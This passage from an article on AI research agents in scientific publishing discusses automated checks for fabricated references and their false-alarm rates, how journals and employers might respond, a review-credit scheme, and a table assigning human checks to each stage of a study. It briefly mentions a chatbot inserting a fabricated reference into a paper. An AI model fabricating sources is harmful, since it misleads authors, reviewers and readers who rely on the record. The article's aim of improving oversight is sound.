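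An automated check before peer review would probably have caught the false reference in the opening case without depending on an alert editor, but it would also produce false alarms. If software wrongly flags one genuine reference in 1,000, and papers have 40 references each, it will flag about 390 of every 10,000 papers that have no fabricated references. At the audit's rate for early 2026, about 36 papers in 10,000 have at least one fabricated reference, so even if the software catches them all, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about 11 to one.

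Editors should therefore respond to a flag by asking the author about it, as the editor who wrote to Topaz did. An author can usually settle the matter in minutes by sending a link to the paper. Automatic rejection would mostly hurt people who cite books, regional journals or other works that databases cover badly.

Journals also need to decide how serious an offence is. ALPSP, a publishers' association, describes 2025 guidance under which editors may retract a paper if someone compromised the publication process, for example through a paper mill or citation manipulation. One false reference that a chatbot added to a sound paper hardly fits that description, and a correction would normally be enough. But if the main conclusion depends on that reference, the editor has to consider retraction whatever the author intended.

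Unlike journals, universities and other employers can see the log files, interview the people involved and require a laboratory to keep its records. arXiv already relies on them in some cases. Sigurðsson says that if an author adds a colleague's name without permission, arXiv would generally refer the matter to the relevant institution. An employer that encourages staff to use agents and rewards staff for the number of papers they produce shares responsibility for what happens when nobody has time to check those papers.

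Giving journals more duties could mean more unpaid work for editors and referees. Törnberg suggests requiring the operators of research agents to earn credits by reviewing and spend them on each submission in proportion to the review it needs. This would shift some of the reviewing work to whoever creates the submissions. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, so the reviews would also need review. Törnberg also introduces MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous agents built to test such rules, and proposes experiments to compare them.

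### A record for the cherry study

These proposals work better together than separately, because each covers an error that another may miss. Signing authors should remain responsible to readers, with a named person for each stage who answers to the other authors. Tools and journals can catch mistakes, but their checks should not excuse an author who did none. For the cherry study, the published record might look like this:

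| Stage | AI's part | Human check | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Searched databases and proposed references | Opened every source behind a main claim | Ecologist |
| Analysis | Wrote all the code and chose the averaging method | Read the formula, ran tests with known answers, compared the other methods | Statistician |
| Draft | Wrote the methods and results | Compared each number with the results file | Lead author |
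| Final file | Corrected the grammar | Compared all references and numbers with the approved draft | Lead author |

The record should also give the name and version of each model, the dates of use and a link to the trace log. It takes perhaps an hour if the team fills it in as they work, and much longer if somebody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

If nobody did a check, the authors can write "none" in the third column. Readers learn more from that than from a general statement that the authors reviewed all AI output, and having to write it may prompt the authors to do the check before they submit. If a reader later asks about the city whose weather station moved, the ecologist may not know the answer, but the table shows that the statistician should answer questions about the averaging, and the log shows which temperatures the code used.
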